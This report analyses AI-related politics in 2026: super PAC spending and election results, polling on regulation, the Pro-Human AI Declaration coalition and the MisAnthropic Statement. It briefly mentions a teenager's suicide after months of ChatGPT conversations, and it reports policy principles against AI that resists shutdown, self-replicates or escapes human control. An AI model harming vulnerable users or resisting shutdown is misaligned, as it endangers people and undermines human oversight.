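Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network also aimed to punish lawmakers who promoted state AI rules.

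Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not go to elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. So two AI companies and their investors funded much of the debate over whether to regulate AI companies. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

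Tech workers and labor unions backed a third organization, the Guardrails Alliance, which two progressive organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched in June 2026. It had raised about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for Leading the Future, according to Blavity. The alliance brought together two groups that usually campaign separately on AI, but few Republican electricians or safety-minded conservatives would join it, because Thomas described its purpose as stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector".

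Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most capable models, ran in the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million and the Guardrails Alliance $250,000 to support him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, the most in any House primary that year.

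The advertisements contained little about catastrophe. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's supporters. Bores was known for a law on catastrophic risk, but he ran an advertisement about Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers who tested AI messages had recommended much the same approach.

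Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had kept out one advocate of regulation, but another won. Its attack may still have taught other state legislators that writing a safety law can bring heavy campaign spending against them, though Lasher's win makes that lesson less clear. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that committees on both sides also spent heavily on state races. Those races matter because states will keep writing AI laws until Congress stops them.

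### Results in the general election

The networks became cautious after June. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

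The table shows four of the closer races in which Sataua identified both the AI spending and the result.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center committee | Annie Andrews (Democrat) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (Democrat), who led 51.5% to 45.7% |
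| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7%, against an independent |

Leading the Future's candidates lost two of these races and won one, while Public First's lost one and won one. Party predicts the results better than AI policy does. Every Democrat in the table won, including the one Leading the Future supported against a Republican backed by Public First. Democrats had a good year and won control of Congress, so Republicans backed by either network mostly lost.

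A widely quoted tally is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because most of the $250 million in its article's title came from cryptocurrency companies. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive races that had been called by the next morning. Cryptocurrency and AI committees were on the losing side in nine of them, and spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency companies spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of an Ohio Senate seat, which he won.

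### Did the issue move votes?

Three national polls from the autumn of 2026 are often cited as evidence that voters cared about AI, but only one measured how much the issue mattered to them. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* surveyed 1,074 likely voters in September, and 64% said the government needed to regulate AI, while 26% preferred to leave it to the market. The share in favor had been 61% in March, a difference within the margin of error. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), though the word "bipartisan" may have added a few points. These two polls show which side voters take, but not whether the issue would decide their vote.

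Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was about level with crime and taxes. Inflation was still far ahead at 61%, followed by jobs and the economy at 44% and health care at 41%. Support for more regulation rose much less over the same ten months, from 60% to 66%. Most people already wanted more regulation at the end of 2025, and the main change was that more of them considered AI a priority.

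Still, that 21% gives equal weight to people who put AI fifth and people who put it first. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization that Bores founded after his defeat. When voters were asked which issues they cared about, AI came last of 13. This result is easier to believe because the organization campaigns on AI and had reason to hope for a better one.

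Navigator also asked which two aspects of AI worried people most. Safety and security came first at 44%, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. But the safety option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so much of its lead may come from people worried about scams.

If AI decided any race, it was most likely South Carolina's. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and made her funding an issue. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. Andrews won by 4.4 points, so the nickname would have made the difference if it persuaded about one voter in 45 to switch sides. It may have, but a national swing toward Democrats could also explain the result, and no published poll separates the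 two effects. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. That is a reasonable reading of the campaigns, but the article doesn't measure how many votes the anger changed.

AI probably moved few votes between candidates in 2026, and concern about data centers probably moved more of them than concern about dangerous models. Where data centers were the only question on the ballot, the industry lost almost every time. The issue had a clearer effect on politicians and donors, who learned that visible AI money could hurt a candidate.

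AI regulation may also be becoming a partisan issue. Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, and Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek scored congressional Republicans at 3.64 and Democrats at 1.97 on data centers, on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The public was still only modestly divided in October, when 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but to pass a safety law they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his administration has so far asked for preemption of state laws in return.

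## Left, right and religious groups: the New Orleans declaration of 2026

A federal safety law will need supporters in both parties, and the main attempt to recruit them together began in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk and other large-scale dangers, invited union staff, clergy, conservatives and progressives to New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. Unlike the musicians, parents and state officials who had united in 2025 against a single clause in a bill, the people in New Orleans had no bill to support or oppose.

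### The meeting

Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel, and none of them knew beforehand who else was coming. Under Chatham House rules, they could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had invited the participants whom Nguyen interviewed. He had already tested the idea at a meeting in Manhattan.

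The institute deliberately excluded the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other events she attended because companies were so large and well funded. The institute had included the industry in its 2017 conference at Asilomar, where it drew up 23 principles. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now lead companies that the new effort was meant to restrain, endorsed those principles.

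Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, was surprised at how quickly people in New Orleans agreed that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to AI and that AI should not become a legal person. At least 94% of those present approved each position. But the institute had chosen the guests, and people who want few rules for AI had little reason to attend.

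A draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on the meeting's website lists about 100 participants and event staff. At least 20 worked for the institute or for other groups concerned mainly with extinction or loss of control. Only one, from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, worked for a labor organization, and none came from an organization of illustrators, authors or musicians. The list may be incomplete, since Nguyen mentions more than one union representative. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, could not attend but helped draft the text.

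### The principles, sorted by worry

The institute published the declaration on March 4, after several workshops and the meeting in New Orleans, according to its press release (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles, but the final text has 33. The draft listed the principle on honesty about AI capabilities twice, which probably explains the difference.

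The institute grouped the principles under five themes: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of family, childhood and community, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. The table sorts the principles by the main worry each one addresses, though some fit more than one row. The principle on criminal penalties for executives, for example, covers both illegal products aimed at children and catastrophic harm.

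| Worry | Principles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and loss of control | 9 | Human control in general (two principles), a conditional ban on superintelligence, off-switches, limits on dangerous designs, review before development, safety standards, honesty about capabilities, and keeping humanity's options open |
| Children, relationships and mental health | 5 | Children's emotional attachment and development, tests of chatbots for mental-health harms, addictive design, and the place of family, friends and faith |
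| Labor | 2 | Sharing AI's benefits broadly, and democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Copyright and creators' pay | 0 | |
| Companies' power and liability | 8 | Monopolies, bailouts, influence over regulators, AI that creates real value, tracing the cause of harm, and legal responsibility (three principles) |
| Users' rights and AI's legal status | 9 | Labels on AI content, honesty about being a machine, privacy, liberty, professional duties, and no legal personhood |

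Labor got little from the declaration. Neither labor principle mentions layoffs, notice, bargaining or software that fires people, all issues that unions have fought over in California and in the AFL-CIO's program. The call to share prosperity broadly could mean higher wages, a tax on AI companies or cheaper goods, and the signers did not have to choose among them.

The declaration offers creators even less. Its preamble warns of AI replacing people as creators, but none of its principles cover licensing, training on copyrighted work or payment. The closest one would give people power over their personal data, including data in training sets. That might help an actor whose face or voice is in a dataset, but a drawing of an animal is not usually personal data.

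Another principle could divide lawyers. It would require AI that does legal, medical, financial or therapeutic work to meet the profession's duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest. This assumes that AI may do such work under the right conditions, whereas New York's chatbot bill would bar AI from doing it.

Six principles would amount to safety regulation if legislators enacted them:

- a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support
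- mechanisms for shutting down powerful systems promptly
- a ban on systems designed so that they can replicate or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
- independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, with the power to prohibit them
- independent safety standards for AI development
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm

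This is far more than California has enacted. Even SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, did not require an outside body to approve a system before development began. The ban on self-improving designs also goes further than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers asked only for tools to slow automated AI development. But the declaration is not binding, and its signers endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles. The pre-release test for chatbots is more specific, but it covers suicidal thoughts and other mental-health harms and does not mention help in making weapons.

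### Signers and absentees

The signers span the political spectrum. Labor signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Individual signers include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Nguyen wrote that she had never seen a broader range of names on one political document.

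Labor's support is narrower than the first reports suggested. Nguyen's article originally included the AFL-CIO because the Future of Life Institute had given the wrong name, and a correction explains that the Tech Institute is a separate entity. The article also names a "Screen Writers Guild", but no writers' union is on the public list of signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The list also doesn't include the building unions that want data centers or the nurses' union that wants to stop them, although the declaration gave both sides one less reason to refuse by not mentioning data centers, electricity or water.

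Several organizations sent people to New Orleans but did not sign the declaration, including the conservative Heritage Foundation (which sent two people), the American Civil Liberties Union, the progressive Roosevelt Institute, the privacy group EPIC and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. An organization may decline to sign for reasons unrelated to the text, such as a rule against joint statements. The National Association of Evangelicals is not on the list of signatories either, although its president, Walter Kim, signed as an individual.

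Three people from the Center for AI Safety also attended, but the center is not among the listed organizations. Encode and the Economic Security Project are listed, so two of the three groups behind California's SB 1047 (one through its parent organization) joined unions and evangelicals in a new coalition.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to support, because the list includes a travel agency and an app developer alongside a national teachers' union, and some small organizations appear twice. The signatures of the largest membership organizations matter more, but even these show only that leaders agreed to the declaration, not how many members had heard of it.

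### What voters want, by party

Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, though support is higher among Democrats. In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more. Democrats were also the most anxious about AI, with 46% more anxious than hopeful, compared with 39% of independents and 34% of Republicans. Republicans were less anxious than independents but slightly more supportive of regulation, though five-point differences between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

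People differed by sex and parenthood about as much as by party. Among women, 45% were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 34% among men. The gap was larger between mothers (46%) and fathers (29%). A campaign on children's safety might therefore reach many Republican women who would not respond to a message about corporate power, though Navigator's summary does not give results for mothers by party.

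The Future of Life Institute had its own poll ready when it published the declaration. Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, asking them to choose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI served people without replacing them, humans stayed in charge, society prevented concentrations of power, children and privacy were protected, and companies answered for harm. In the second, progress moved fast, heavy rules were avoided, safety came mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decided what worked. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% chose the first and 10% the second.

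That question exaggerates agreement. The first statement combines several popular aims, so a mother who cares only about chatbots and a libertarian who cares only about privacy would both choose it. The second mentions speed but none of the benefits it might bring, such as new medicines or a lead over China. The 67% support for safety measures in Inquire's poll of Iowa and Ohio is more useful because the poll question mentioned a cost.

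The separate items are more informative, though they also leave out the policies' downsides. Of the respondents, 69% agreed with a ban on superintelligence until it was safe and had public support, 9% disagreed, and about 22% had no clear view. More people supported criminal penalties for executives (77%) than independent safety standards (72%). But the question on penalties covered both products aimed at children and catastrophic harm, so it doesn't show how many people would support penalties for catastrophic harm alone.

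Large majorities of both parties' voters chose the first vision. Trump voters chose it by 73% to 14%, and 89% of Harris voters chose it. The margin of error for the whole sample was 4.7 points, which implies a simple random sample of about 435 people (0.25 × (1.96/0.047)²). If each party's voters made up about half of that sample, each group's margin would be about 6.6 points for a percentage near one half. The 16-point gap between them is larger than sampling error can easily explain, so the two groups differed even on this favorable question.

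### What is known about faith

There is much less polling on religion. Navigator's summary gives no results by religion, and the institute reports only how Trump and Harris voters answered. The most relevant survey evidence is about hypothetical AI that has experiences of its own. More religious people were more likely to want such AI regulated or banned. This fits the declaration's principle against legal personhood for AI, which would also forbid companies to design systems that deserve it.

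Religious signers may have other reasons that no survey has measured. One of the declaration's principles lists faith communities with family and friendship as bonds that AI should not replace, and another protects religious practice. These reasons don't depend on believing that AI might kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. A pastor might support labels on chatbots but be unsure about a review of model training.

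A religious leader's signature is also weak evidence of what their congregation thinks. Churchgoers may vote by party and pay little attention to a statement on AI, or they may trust a pastor more than a think tank. Surveying people about their religious attendance and their views on specific safety rules would help settle this.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute had already brought some of the same people together in October 2025. Its statement that month demanded only a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The declaration repeats both conditions in almost the same words. The page with Hardin's press release shows that Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson were among the first signers of the October statement. All five later signed the declaration.

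The organizations that joined Bannon and Rice in March 2026, especially unions and parents' groups, were more of a novelty than the unlikely pairing itself. The longer list of principles helped to bring these groups in, but it also made superintelligence one demand among 33, so a signer could ignore it and campaign on protecting children instead.

### A statement against one company

The Center for AI Safety organized a different kind of alliance around *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that Anthropic was not a safe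 AI company. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories were an even stranger mix than the people in New Orleans. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founder of PauseAI. Others included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which supports openly shared models; Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild; and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey on extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

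They could agree because the statement does not propose a rule. An accelerationist can take "self-serving regulation" to mean that Anthropic wants too many rules, which would burden its rivals, while a safety campaigner can take it to mean that the company wants rules too weak to restrain it. The center takes the second view. Constantin reports that it accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of dropping, in February, its commitments to pause on its own.

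The lobbying charge has some basis, since Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, but the company later supported SB 53, which the center's allies co-sponsored.

Investors do not seem to have been put off. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a record initial public offering that initially valued it at $1.5 trillion. A statement about one company might still change how legislators treat that company's advice. It is much less useful for passing a law, because the accelerationists and PauseAI would presumably disagree over any draft.

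### Money, vague wording and the role of government

The Future of Life Institute convened the meeting in New Orleans, wrote the preamble and commissioned the poll. It also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It is fair to ask whether the coalition would exist without the institute. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI, and AFP reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House thought the institute's work would help China.

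The charge that the opposition is manufactured does not fit the polls well, since organizations with no stake in the declaration also find that most Americans want more regulation. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union and the institute had unknowingly been on "parallel tracks" and had arrived at similar safeguards. Allen thought people could inspire such a movement but not engineer it.

Money can still affect which of a coalition's concerns get attention. In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy signed the declaration, said money had polarized the field into camps, which hurt policy responses at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. She was speaking about the wider debate, but her complaint would apply to the declaration if the institute spent its budget mainly on the nine principles about control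 and left the two about labor to the unions.

The declaration is easy to sign but hard to use because its wording is vague. It doesn't define scientific consensus or specify who would judge it, how strong public support must be, or which systems count as powerful. SB 53, by comparison, has a threshold of 10^26 operations and a list of reportable incidents. Project Liberty Institute, one of the signers, said publicly that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Weingarten responds that a coalition starts with a statement of principles and then uses its combined numbers to press lawmakers. That order is reasonable, but it postpones the coalition's disagreements.

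The most serious disagreement is probably over the role of government. Independent review that can prohibit a system requires an official body that companies cannot ignore. Many progressives would welcome a new agency, but many of Bannon's listeners would fear it or whoever might run it next. The declaration does not name a regulator, and one of its principles rejects major transitions imposed by corporate or government decree.

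Voters are also divided over who should regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to select up to three bodies they would most trust to do it, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, 21% an international organization, and 21% AI companies. Independent experts could write standards, but only a government could punish companies for breaking them.

Javorsky answered such doubts by citing participants, who kept telling her that they would not have "the luxury" of debating other issues unless they got AI right. People who expect a loss of human control have good reason to set aside a dispute about federal agencies. Those who signed mainly out of concern for children or jobs have less reason, since they could get much of what they want from separate laws.

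### What the signers have done since March

Some of the work since March has been gathering more signatures. The campaign group Ekō wants a million people to endorse the declaration before it reaches policymakers and executives. On its page, *Pro Human Declaration*, Ekō asks readers to stand up to billionaires such as Musk and Altman. That tone suits Ekō's progressive members, and possibly Bannon, who also attacks technology "oligarchs", but it is less like the language of a church or a family-policy institute.

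Five days after the declaration came out, Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, with a focus on companion chatbots. This is a practical result, but the agreement is with the institute alone and would not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

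The new Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organizations and plans to coordinate policy at the state, federal and international levels. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, and Tomicah Tillemann, who signed the declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute. The coalition says its members work in technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research. That description doesn't mention the labor and religious groups whose involvement made the declaration unusual, although some may belong under "advocacy".

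The institute organized the largest joint event, the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, to press Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). Curi's *Scoop* (2026) listed Senators Bernie Sanders and Marsha Blackburn, Bannon, Weingarten and Alex Bores among the planned speakers. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had quit Anthropic, and Salvatore Cordileone, San Francisco's Catholic archbishop, were also due to speak.

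Sanders and Blackburn had already written different proposals. Sanders's would halt data center construction, while Blackburn's broadly follows the priorities of the White House, which wants to override state laws on AI development. The senators can call together for human control of AI, but unions and safety groups would have to decide which bill to support, or write a third. The signers do not seem to have agreed on a bill of their own.

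Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, signed the declaration and was due to speak. She wants Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, but told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of it in return for "a bad AI law". Republicans could well offer parents that kind of trade, since Senator Ted Cruz has made child safety a priority while negotiating a wider AI bill.
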